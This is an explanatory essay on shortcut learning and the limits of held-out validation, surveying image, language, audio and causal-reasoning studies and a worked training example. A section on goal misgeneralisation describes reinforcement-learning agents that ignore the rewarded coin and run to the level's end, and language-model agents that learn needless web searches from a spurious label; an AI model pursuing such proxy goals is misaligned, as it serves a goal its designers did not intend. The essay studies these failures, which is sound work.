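# Shortcut learning, systematic generalisation and whether held-out validation justifies trust in deployed neural networks

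## What are shortcuts, systematic generalisation and held-out validation?

A neural network is a mathematical function that uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input such as a photograph into an output such as the label "star". A deep network passes the input through several layers of weights in succession. Engineers train the network rather than write its decision rule by hand. They collect examples whose right answers they already know, run them through the network, measure the error of its outputs, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce that error. They repeat this until the average error over the examples is low. The procedure is designed only to reduce error. A network trained on bird pictures is given images and labels, but no explanation of what distinguishes a duck from other birds.

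A network with enough weights can memorise its training examples, so a low error on them is weak evidence that it can handle new ones. In held-out validation, engineers therefore shuffle their examples before training, set some aside as a test set, and score the finished network on that set. Moritz Hardt, in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems), calls the split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace its rise to the late 1980s, when, after years of grand promises about artificial intelligence, the American defence research agency DARPA began to judge projects by their performance on unseen data.

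The distribution of the data is the pattern of probabilities with which each possible example turns up. Examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) if they all come from one distribution and no example affects which others turn up. A random split gives the training set and the test set the same distribution. If the examples are i.i.d., the held-out score then estimates, within a margin that statisticians can calculate, how well the network would do on further examples from that distribution. A distribution shift is a difference between the training distribution and the distribution of the data that the network is used on. A new camera, a move to another country or the passing of a few years can cause one. Data from the training distribution are in-distribution (ID), and data from any other are out-of-distribution (OOD).

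### Stars and moons

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use a toy example to show that a network can do well on held-out data by using a shortcut. They trained a small network with three fully connected layers to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The i.i.d. test pictures kept this arrangement, and the network labelled them easily. When the researchers broke the link between object and position, the network did no better than random guessing, because it had been classifying the pictures by position. Stars had appeared on both sides and at both heights, so even this shortcut required the network to combine side and height.

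Geirhos and colleagues use the example to set out four classes of decision rule, each lying inside the one before:

1. All possible rules. Most are useless, like the rule of answering "star" wherever the picture contains a white pixel, which both stars and moons do.
2. Rules that fit the training data. Some of these overfit, meaning that they give the right answers for the training pictures and wrong ones for fresh pictures from the same distribution.
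3. Rules that also pass the i.i.d. test. For stars and moons there are at least three, because a network can go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels (the moons are smaller than the stars).
4. The intended rule, which is the one the designers wanted. Here it is shape, and it keeps working when position or size changes.

A shortcut is a rule that passes the i.i.d. test but fails where its cue and the intended answer come apart. Five rules for the stars and moons would fare as follows:

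| Rule | Training pictures | I.i.d. test | Test with positions randomised | Test with sizes randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Star" if any pixel is white | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Stored answers to the training pictures | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Position | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Number of white pixels | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Shape | passes | passes | passes | passes |

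A network could pass the i.i.d. test by using position, pixel count or shape, and more test pictures from the same source would not show which. The two right-hand columns separate these cues only in part. A network that counted white pixels would pass the test that the real network failed, and anyone who had thought only of position would wrongly conclude that it recognised shapes. An OOD test can expose a shortcut only if it changes the cue that the shortcut uses, so the tester has to think of that cue first or change it by chance.

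Nothing in the training pictures marks shape as the right answer, and Geirhos and colleagues grant that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a retelling for a wider audience by three of the same researchers, concludes that there was no reason to expect the network to prefer shape, since position and shape both solve the problem as posed. When several rules fit the data equally well, which one a network learns depends on its inductive bias, meaning everything in the architecture and the training that favours one rule over another. According to Geirhos and colleagues, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the picture, could not have taken the position shortcut.

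Researchers still use the definition, though it is not mathematically formal. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) starts from the wording of Geirhos and colleagues and says that the field has no unified formal definition. Formal versions exist for particular settings. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) gives one for robots that act on a camera image and a verbal instruction. Let T be the task named in the instruction and Z an irrelevant feature of the scene, such as the colour of a tablecloth. The two are correlated in the training data, which the paper writes as I(T; Z) > 0, where I is mutual information and is zero only when knowing T gives no information about Z. The intended policy picks its action from the instruction and the relevant parts of the scene, whereas a shortcut policy uses Z in place of the instruction. In-distribution tests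 keep the training pairings of task and tablecloth, so both policies do well. OOD tests swap the pairings, and the paper counts how often the robot attempts the task previously paired with the tablecloth instead of the instructed one.

### The horse, and other names for the problem

Researchers knew about this failure long before they called it shortcut learning. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, finds four terms in use for the same problem (the three in its title and "Clever Hans behaviour"), mostly without exact definitions. The terms refer to different parts of the problem. A spurious correlation is a statistical link in the data between the label and something irrelevant to the task. In the survey's running example, a set of bird photographs, waterbirds mostly appear against water and landbirds against land. Such a link becomes a shortcut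 only when a model bases its decisions on it. In causal language, a confounder is a common cause. A bird's build and abilities explain both why it lives near water and why it counts as a waterbird, so background and label are correlated although neither causes the other.

Some of these links exist in the world, such as the one between waterbirds and water. Others come from how people gathered the data. If every waterbird picture in a collection carried a photographer's signature and no landbird picture did, the signature would predict the label perfectly in that collection but nowhere else. An older name for this kind of problem is "dataset bias". Whether a link is spurious also depends on the purpose. If the task were to sort the photographs by habitat, relying on the bird instead of the background would be the shortcut.

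In the early twentieth century, the retired schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten exhibited his horse, Clever Hans, in Germany as an animal that could count, calculate, read and spell, tapping out answers with his hoof. A commission of thirteen investigated in 1904 and correctly found no trickery. Hans also answered strangers' questions correctly when von Osten asked none.

The psychologist Oskar Pfungst, in *Clever Hans*, describes the experiments that settled the question. When the horse, Hans, was shown number cards, 98% of his 42 answers were right if the questioner knew the number, and 8% of 49 were right if nobody present had seen it. For addition, two people each whispered a number in his ear, so that neither knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the experimenters knew the result. In trials with blinders, he was right 89% of the time when he could see the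 questioner and 6% when he could not. Pfungst eventually found the signal by watching von Osten. After asking a question, the questioner involuntarily bent forward a little, and Hans began tapping. At the right number, the questioner jerked his head slightly upward, and Hans stopped.

The public performances resemble an i.i.d. test. The questioner knew the answer and stood in view, so more successes would not have strengthened the case that Hans could do arithmetic. Pfungst's tests were informative because they separated the cue from the answer. This took care, because the first blinders were too small and the horse strained to see past them. Pfungst suspects that such trials led to a Berlin newspaper's report that Hans could answer with his eyes covered.

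Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) applied the name to image classifiers in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. They compared a deep network with a classifier based on Fisher vectors, an older technique, on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both had excellent test accuracy on the category "horse". The researchers then computed which pixels had contributed most to each decision. These showed the horse and its rider for the deep network, but for the Fisher-vector classifier they were in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag that nobody had noticed. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". The deep network also used a shortcut, recognising aeroplanes partly by the padding that the engineers had added at the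 edges of the pictures to make them square. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, have since found the effect in models that learn from unlabelled data. Many other models are built on these and can inherit the flaw.

### New combinations of familiar parts

Held-out validation can also miss failures of systematic generalisation, which need not involve any misleading cue. Systematic generalisation, also called compositional generalisation, means handling new combinations of familiar parts by the rules that governed the old ones. In an example from Lake and Baroni (2017), *Generalization without Systematicity*, somebody who learns that "to dax" is a verb for some action understands "dax twice" without having heard it before, because "twice" means the same as it does in "sing twice". The paper describes the underlying capacity as an algebraic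 ability to produce and understand a potentially infinite number of new combinations of known components.

A random split is a poor test of systematic generalisation. Suppose that a set of commands contains "walk twice", "run twice", "jump twice" and thousands of longer phrases built from them. Nearly every command in the test set is new as a whole, but the training set contains many commands that share most of its parts in much the same arrangement. A network can do well by combining fragments that it saw in training. To find out whether it has learned the rule for "twice", the tester must hold back a whole family of combinations, for instance every phrase that combines "dax" with another word, so that "dax" appears in training only by itself. Lake and Baroni built an artificial command language, SCAN, for such tests. The recurrent networks of the time did very well on the random split and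 very badly when the test required the rule.

Shortcuts and failures of systematicity are different faults. The stars-and-moons network used the wrong feature, whereas a network that cannot handle "dax twice" may be using the right words but lack a rule that applies to a new word. Neither fault necessarily lowers the score on a test set drawn at random from the same pool as the training data.

### Relying on a model that has passed

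Freiesleben and Zezulka treat a held-out test score as a measurement and write the step from score to conclusion as M(F) ∧ A → I, where the measured performance M of a set of models F, together with assumptions A, supports an inference I. Inferring only that the model would do about as well on more data from the same distribution requires modest assumptions. The test data must be i.i.d., there must be enough of them, and they must have played no part in building the model. Most people who deploy a model want to infer more than that. For example, a hospital that buys a model to read scans wants to know how well it will work on next year's patients, scanned on the hospital's own machines. That inference also assumes that nothing the model depends on will have changed, which the test score cannot establish.

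Geirhos and colleagues say that the i.i.d. assumption rarely holds in real settings, and repeat another researcher's description of it as "the big lie in machine learning". Hardt points out that, even before deployment, evaluators of models trained on large parts of the internet cannot be sure that the test examples were held out, because they do not know what was in the training data.

The answer also depends on what kind of confidence is meant. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, many philosophers would not describe relying on a chair or the weather as trust. Annette Baier, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, holds that trust can be betrayed, while mere reliance can only be disappointed. Evidence about a neural network's error rates bears on reliance, and whether anyone can trust a network in Baier's sense is a separate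 question. Reliance is always for some purpose. For example, a chair that safely holds someone sitting down to read may not hold someone standing on it to change a light bulb.

Standards bodies define validation in terms of an intended use. NIST, the American standards institute, uses the definition in the quality standard ISO 9000, under which validation is confirmation by objective evidence that the "requirements for a specific intended use or application have been fulfilled". Held-out validation requires only a pool of data and a random split, not an intended use. A model might be fit to flag suspected fractures in adult wrist X-rays at one hospital, where a radiologist also reads every image, but unfit to read children's X-rays unsupervised at another, and its held-out score would be the same in both places.

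## What is the evidence that models rely on shortcuts?

A model's accuracy can fall on unfamiliar data for reasons other than shortcuts, such as darker photographs or longer sentences. To show that a network relies on a cue, an experiment has to separate the cue from the answer, as Pfungst's did. Researchers can add or remove the suspected cue, make it conflict with the intended answer, or delete information that the task requires and check whether the model still succeeds.

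### Backgrounds and textures

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) measured how much worse an animal classifier does in unfamiliar places. It used 57,868 pictures from 20 camera traps in the American Southwest. These cameras are triggered by heat or motion and stay in one place, so each records much the same background every time. A network trained on pictures from ten of the traps mislabelled 19% of the pictures those traps had taken on other days, and 41% of the pictures from nine traps that had supplied no training pictures.

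Camera type, flash and viewing angle differed between sites as well as background, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of backgrounds on the network. When the researchers cropped each picture to the animal, which removes most of the background, the error rates were 8% at the familiar sites and 20% at the new ones. Cropping roughly halved the gap in percentage points, but the error rate at the new sites was still more than double the rate at the familiar ones. Backgrounds may therefore explain part of the gap. The paper also shows a commercial image-labelling service recognising cows in a pasture and missing cows on a beach, which is more direct evidence of reliance on backgrounds but comes from only a handful of pictures. *WildIng* (2026) still uses the camera-trap data, testing a wildlife model on them and on pictures from the African savanna.

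In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether convolutional networks recognise objects by shape, as many researchers assumed. The networks had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They did much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings, which have little or no texture, but this result was ambiguous because networks often fail on any picture that looks very unlike their training data. The team therefore used software that repaints one picture with the surface of another to make 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used only originals that all four of their networks had labelled correctly.

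People and four networks sorted these pictures into 16 categories. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a standard network, and 17.2% to 42.9% for the other three. This is direct evidence that the networks relied on texture, because every picture offered both cues and the answer showed which one was used. The percentages exclude the many answers that matched neither cue, which occurred because some of the repainted pictures were hard for both people and networks.

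One objection is that texture is good evidence of what an object is, since elephant skin usually belongs to an elephant. A network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to show most shapes, still had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet photographs. Making texture uninformative during training also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs. A ResNet-50 trained on a version of ImageNet in which every picture had the texture of a randomly chosen painting gave 81% shape answers, compared with 22% for a normally trained network, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 60.2% rather than 76.1%.

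The objection is right that relying on a cue is not automatically a fault. It depends on the task, as with the backgrounds of the bird photographs. Texture misleads only when an object's surface is not typical of its kind, as with a stuffed toy elephant. The experiment shows what the networks were using, and someone who knows where a network will be used has to decide whether that matters. There was a practical reason to care, because the network trained on repainted pictures coped better with almost every distortion the researchers tried, except blur. Using repainted pictures did not have to reduce accuracy, which was 76.7% after training on both kinds of picture and then further training on the ordinary ones.

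### Sentence pairs

In natural language inference, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). For two large data sets, SNLI and MultiNLI, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each type.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Each label describes how a hypothesis relates to its premise, so without the premises the classifier should have done no better than always guessing the most common label, which is right about 35% of the time. It was right on 67% of SNLI and on 52% to 54% of MultiNLI's two test sets.

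The workers' habits explain this. They often wrote a contradiction by adding "no" or "nobody", or by saying that somebody was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. "Cat" was common in contradictions, probably because many SNLI premises describe photographs of dogs. To write a neutral hypothesis, workers tended to add a purpose, as in the example from their instructions, where puppies are running "to catch a stick".

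These scores show that the hypotheses gave the labels away, but not that a model with access to both sentences used those clues. To investigate that, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test examples into those the hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and those it got wrong ("hard"). Three leading models of the time scored 92% to 93% on the easy SNLI examples and 69% to 73% on the hard ones. The researchers conclude that the models relied heavily on the giveaway words. The gap fits that conclusion, but the hard examples may also be harder for other reasons. With three possible labels, accuracy of about 70% on the hard set also means that the models got a good deal of information from the premise.

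The problem is difficult to fix because it lies in how often certain words accompany certain labels. Gururangan and colleagues point out that no individual example is wrong. If someone deleted every contradiction containing "no", the word would become a sign of the other two labels.

Replacing the crowd workers with language models has not solved the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers that read only the hypothesis also do well on examples written by language models. Classifiers trained on one language model's examples did much better on other language models' examples than on SNLI, which crowd workers wrote, so the language models may share writing habits. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) found that "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" are still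 the strongest signs of contradiction for a hypothesis-only model.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested models that did read both sentences. They suspected that models trained on MultiNLI answered "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appeared in the premise. This rule usually works on the MultiNLI training set, where 2,158 examples support it and 261 contradict it. But it gives the wrong answer for the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor". The researchers used templates to build a test set called HANS, which has 30,000 sentence pairs. The rule applies to every pair but gives the right answer for only half of them.

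BERT, then one of the best language models, scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test set. HANS tests whether a model follows the rule that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. BERT was right on 95% to 99% of HANS pairs where this rule gave the correct answer, but on only 4% to 16% where it misled, depending on the type of sentence. Guessing would have scored 50%. BERT was wrong on every pair that simply swapped subject and object. Scores this far below chance are more informative than scores near it, because a model that was only confused would have erred in both directions, and nearly all of BERT's errors went the way the rule predicts. McCoy and colleagues still describe the behaviour only as consistent with the rule, which is justified because HANS contains no pairs without overlapping words for comparison.

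HANS is difficult, but general difficulty does not explain BERT's lopsided errors on it. Crowd workers averaged 76% on HANS, even after the researchers had excluded 105 people who failed simple control questions, while workers in another study averaged 92% on MultiNLI. But the HANS workers did about equally well on the two halves of the test (75% where the answer was entailment and 77% where it was not), and three people with training in linguistics scored 97%. HANS is good evidence about which rule a model follows, but the score is a poor guide to how often that rule will fail in use, because the test makers chose examples so that half contradict the rule, whereas about one in nine of the relevant examples in MultiNLI do.

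McCoy and colleagues then retrained BERT with 30,000 additional sentence pairs that followed the HANS templates but did not appear in HANS. Its accuracy on HANS rose to about 100%, while its accuracy on the MultiNLI test set went from 84.1% to 84.4%. The two versions had nearly the same held-out score, even though only the retrained one handled swapped subjects and objects.

The retrained model had not necessarily learned the general rule. In a further experiment, the researchers left some sentence types out of the additional training. BERT handled several of these, but it got every passive sentence wrong when the correct answer was entailment. The researchers think it had learned to answer "not entailed" for every passive because the extra examples still included many passives with that label.

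### Tests on newer models

Those models had each learned one narrow task from one data set. Vision-language models, which answer free-form questions about pictures, learn from data so large and varied that nobody can list all the correlations in it. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore started from a model's mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures incorrectly. GPT-4o itself flagged 1,717 of these errors as possibly caused by a spurious correlation, and human reviewers accepted 194 of them. In a typical case, the picture shows an umbrella on a sunny day and the model answers that it is raining.

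To build the SpuriVerse benchmark, researchers generated ten pictures with the misleading cue and ten without it for each accepted case, keeping the question and correct answer the same. They kept the 124 cases in which the cue lowered at least one of three models' accuracy by 30 percentage points or more. None of the 15 models tested on the original pictures scored above 37.9%, which is below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. The models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources.

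The objection that the cases were hand-picked is stronger here than it was for HANS. The researchers chose questions that GPT-4o had got wrong, then kept those in which the cue had a large effect, so the selection partly explains the low scores. The 124 cases amount to about 1% of GPT-4o's errors, though the screening may have missed others. The difference in accuracy between these and ordinary questions cannot be attributed to the cue alone, because the questions themselves differ. The evidence of reliance comes from the selection step, which compared pictures with and without the cue for the same question. It shows that many different cues of this kind can mislead large models, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have since superseded them.

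Yang and colleagues also investigated whether models could learn to resist such cues in general. They fine-tuned two smaller models, meaning that they trained them further, on generated pictures for some of the cues, and tested them on cues that had not appeared in this training:

| Model and further training | Original pictures, unseen cues | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, none | 35.2% | 81.2% |
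| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, misleading pictures | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, misleading and ordinary pictures | 64.8% | 74.5% |
| Llama-3.2-11B, none | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3.2-11B, misleading pictures | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Llama-3.2-11B, misleading and ordinary pictures | 71.2% | 64.7% |

The researchers interpret the gain as a general skill of attending to the whole scene, and the loss on ordinary questions as a sign that the models had relied on shortcuts to answer them. But a model could also have done well by learning to avoid the answer that the most prominent cue suggests, because that answer is wrong in every misleading picture. This habit would carry over to unseen cues and lower scores on ordinary questions, where the most prominent cue usually suggests the right answer. Warning a model in its instructions about misleading features helped less, raising Qwen's score from 37.9% to 51.6%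 in a separate comparison.

Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, tested much newer language models by deleting information from questions about cause and effect. They generated the yes-or-no questions with CLADDER, a program released in 2023. Each question describes which variables affect which others, gives some probabilities, and asks, for instance, whether doing one thing would make another more likely. GPT-5.5 scored 94.7% on freshly generated questions when it reasoned before answering. The researchers then deleted the background and the description of the causal structure, which formal causal reasoning needs to reach a unique answer. The accuracy of five frontier models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they deleted probabilities, making the answer impossible to calculate, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

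CLADDER's templates contain patterns that could explain this. In one type of question, the correct answer depends only on whether the wording is "affect" or "not affect". In another, comparing the first two probabilities nearly always gives the answer. A random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, reached 87% using features such as the length of the question, a few key words and which probability was larger. Small changes could also have large effects. When the researchers removed "hard" from "hard-working" in one question, GPT-5.2's accuracy over 100 attempts fell from 100% to about zero.

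Clarke and colleagues think it most likely that the models met CLADDER questions in training and learned these patterns. This is an inference, because public copies of the questions are plentiful but the companies do not disclose their training data. The models might instead assume the simplest causal structure when a question states none, or fall back on general knowledge about the variables when numbers are missing. Scores fell by many points when the numbers were removed, so the models had been using them. Even so, the deletions show that a high CLADDER score does not require the reasoning that CLADDER is supposed to test.

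The researchers also tested the models on another benchmark, CounterBench, where every commercial model scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, about the same as guessing. They take this as evidence that success on CLADDER does not carry over. The result is hard to interpret, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 scored almost the same despite years of progress between them, and the random forest, trained only on CLADDER, got 79.1%. Something about the questions or the required one-word answers may be responsible.

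In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) deliberately introduced correlations into the training data. They trained classifiers to recognise five kinds of sound. In one version of the data, every clip of a target sound also contained a second sound that appeared in no other clips. For example, all the applause clips contained laughter. In another version, no clip contained the second sound. They tested both classifiers on clips with and without it. The score is the average of the share of target clips that a classifier recognised and the share of other clips that it correctly rejected, so guessing would give about 0.5.

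| Target and accompanying sound | Trained with it, tested with it | Trained with it, tested without it | Trained without it, tested with it | Trained without it, tested without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid, female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Bird, wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Car, male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Applause, laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
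| Dog, clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The first two columns of scores show a statistically significant fall for every pair except the dog and the clock. The last two show whether the clips without the accompanying sound were simply harder. For liquid and cars they were not, as the classifiers trained without speech did equally well on clips with and without it, so the evidence of reliance is strong. The evidence is weaker for birds, because the classifier trained without wind also did worse on the windless clips, and about half of the fall may come from the clips themselves. The dog classifier did not come to depend on the clock, even though a clock accompanied every dog in its training data.

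### When the shortcut governs action

Shortcuts can determine how a model acts as well as how it labels inputs. In reinforcement learning, a model called an agent acts in an environment, and training uses rewards to make the rewarded behaviour more likely. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

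The agent missed the coin but still avoided the obstacles. Its reward alone would have looked much the same if it had fallen into the first pit. Langosco and colleagues call such cases goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but behaves as if it had a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. They consider this potentially more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can do more damage.

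The agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level rather than following the rule "run to the right". The researchers tested this by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The part of the network that estimates future reward had learned something different. Its estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and they did not change noticeably when a coin was in view. The coin still influenced the agent's actions somewhat, since the agent collected it more often than an agent that could not see it would have by accident.

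In another game, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When then offered a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. This is a cue conflict like the cat with elephant skin, and it raises the same question of legitimacy, because nothing in the training had indicated whether the agent should follow colour or shape.

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original result and found that agents learned to find coins anywhere if the training levels spread the coins over the last fifth of the course. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that saw coins only at the end during rewarded training, but came to pursue the coin as it went on learning in the altered levels without any reward.

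Agents built on language models can learn similar shortcuts about when to use their tools. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. The model could search the web or run code. In one set-up, every factual question and no mathematics problem carried a label that looked like a reference to a web index. The label had no bearing on whether a search was needed.

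The researchers then gave the trained model mathematics problems with and without the label. On a set of school-level problems, it searched the web in 0.9% of cases without the label and 40.1% with it. Only the label differed, so this is direct evidence that the model relied on it. Before the training, the label had made almost no difference. A test that checked only final answers would have missed the shortcut almost completely, because accuracy fell only from 84.4% without the label to 83.0% with it. The model could ignore the search results and still solve the problem.

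The effect did not appear everywhere. Attaching code-like labels to the mathematics problems in training did not lead to a comparable rise in needless code on factual questions. The researchers attribute this to the model having become much better at the factual questions during training but barely improving at mathematics, which left no well-learned habit for the label to trigger. The label's meaning also mattered, since code-like labels on the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points. When the cue was instead an instruction about the answer's format, the effect depended on the strength of the correlation. Needless searches on harder mathematics problems rose by 11.7 points when 80% of the training examples with the cue were factual questions, but did not rise when 70% were.

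These results come from one small model, artificial labels and a single training run for each condition, so the threshold in particular may differ for other systems. When the researchers had a second language model judge whether each use of a tool was necessary, and reduced the reward when it was not, the label made almost no difference to how often the agent searched.

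## Why does training favour shortcuts?

A network may learn a shortcut because the shortcut is the most accurate rule that can be learned from the training data. But networks also learn shortcuts when the intended feature alone would have given perfect accuracy. In those cases, the training data contain the shortcut, but only the network's inductive bias can explain why the network uses it.

### When the shortcut is the best rule

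In Colored MNIST, a network has to sort handwritten digits into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a network that identifies every digit correctly is right only 75% of the time. Each digit is red or green, and the colour matches the label 80% of the time in one part of the training data and 90% in the other. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, trained a network on both parts together. It scored 23.7% on test digits whose colour matched the label only 10% of the time. A network trained on grey digits scored 73.0%.

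The network trained with colour was right to use it, judged by its training data. When colour and shape indicated different labels, colour was correct more often, so the best rule for that distribution follows colour. More examples from the same source would not have changed this.

In many tasks, the shortcut adds no information about the label once the intended feature is known. In the waterbird photographs, for example, the bird alone determines the label, so a network could reach zero error without using the background. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, point out that standard training still produces networks that depend on the background.

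### A worked example

Logistic regression is simple enough to show how this can happen. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score. It predicts the label +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. Suppose that there are two features:

- The core feature has size 1 and always has the same sign as the label.
- The shortcut has size 3 and has the same sign as the label in 90% of examples. The other 10% are the exceptions.

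The margin m of an example is its label times its score, so it is positive when the prediction is right and large when the model is also confident. Training reduces the average of log(1 + e^(−m)), known as log-loss or cross-entropy, which is also the usual loss for classification networks. Each example pushes each weight by the label times the feature times 1/(1 + e^m). This last factor is 0.5 when all weights are zero and shrinks towards zero as the model becomes confident and correct.

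The first push on the core weight is therefore 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. For the shortcut, the label times the feature is +3 in 90% of examples and −3 in 10%, which averages 2.4, so the push is 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.2. With a learning rate of 1 (the multiplier that sets the size of each step), the weights after one step are 0.5 and 1.2. The core feature then contributes 0.5 to the score and the shortcut contributes 1.2 × 3 = 3.6. The shortcut's larger size increases both its gradient and its contribution to the score. An ordinary example has a margin of 4.1, but an exception has a margin of 0.5 − 3.6 = −3.1. The model gets every exception wrong, although the core feature is right in all of them.

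Further training corrects this. With a learning rate of 0.1, the contributions develop as follows:

| Steps | Core feature | Shortcut | Margin of an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.36 | −0.31 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 1.51 | −1.21 |
| 100 | about 1.5 | about 1.5 | about 0 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 6.4 | 1.1 | 5.3 |
| 10 million | 13.3 | 1.1 | 12.2 |

After about a hundred steps, the model begins to classify the exceptions correctly. The shortcut's contribution settles near 1.1, where the pushes from the ordinary examples and the exceptions cancel. The core feature's contribution keeps growing, but only as the logarithm of training time.

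If training continued forever, the shortcut's share of the score would fall to zero. When some set of weights classifies the data perfectly, gradient descent on this loss slowly approaches the maximum-margin solution, which is the smallest set of weights that gives every example a margin of at least 1. If c is the core weight and s is the shortcut weight, ordinary examples require c + 3s ≥ 1 and exceptions require c − 3s ≥ 1. Adding these gives c ≥ 1, so the smallest solution is c = 1 and s = 0.

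This depends on the training set containing exceptions. Without them, the only constraint is c + 3s ≥ 1, and the smallest solution is c = 0.1 and s = 0.3. An exception encountered after deployment would then have a margin of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the model would get it wrong. The maximum-margin solution is the same whether 10% or 0.1% of the training examples are exceptions.

### Why large networks may keep the shortcut

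In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) also start by asking why real networks use the shortcut if the maximum-margin solution ignores it in such a simple case.

Part of their answer is that training time is finite. They prove that, in tasks of this kind, the ratio between the shortcut's contribution and the core feature's shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time, and that it shrinks more slowly when the spurious correlation is stronger. In the table above, a thousand times more training roughly halves the ratio.

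To check that this matters in neural networks, they built a data set in which every image appeared once with a cue that agreed with the label and once with a cue that disagreed. They then made a second data set by duplicating the agreeing images until these outnumbered the others by ten to one. Duplicates do not change the maximum-margin solution, so training to that limit would give the same result on both data sets. But the networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the cue, which is good evidence that the correlation's early influence lasts through a normal training run.

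Large networks can also deal with the exceptions by memorising them. Puli and colleagues added 298 features of random noise to a two-feature problem like the one above, with a shortcut of size 10. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples, and it classified all of them correctly, with a training loss of about one billionth. On test data where the shortcut was right only 10% of the time, the model scored below 40%, worse than guessing, even after 50,000 passes through the training data.

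The noise features let the model correct each exception almost individually while the shortcut handles the other examples. Suppose the model sets its noise weights in proportion to one exception's noise values. With 300 noise features, that exception's score rises by about 300 units, but any other example's score moves by only about 17 (the square root of 300), because its noise is unrelated. Puli and colleagues prove that combining the shortcut with noise in this way needs smaller weights than using the core feature, provided that the shortcut is large enough, the exceptions are few and there are enough noise features. The maximum-margin solution then depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature, and longer training does not help. This happened even though the model had fewer weights than training examples.

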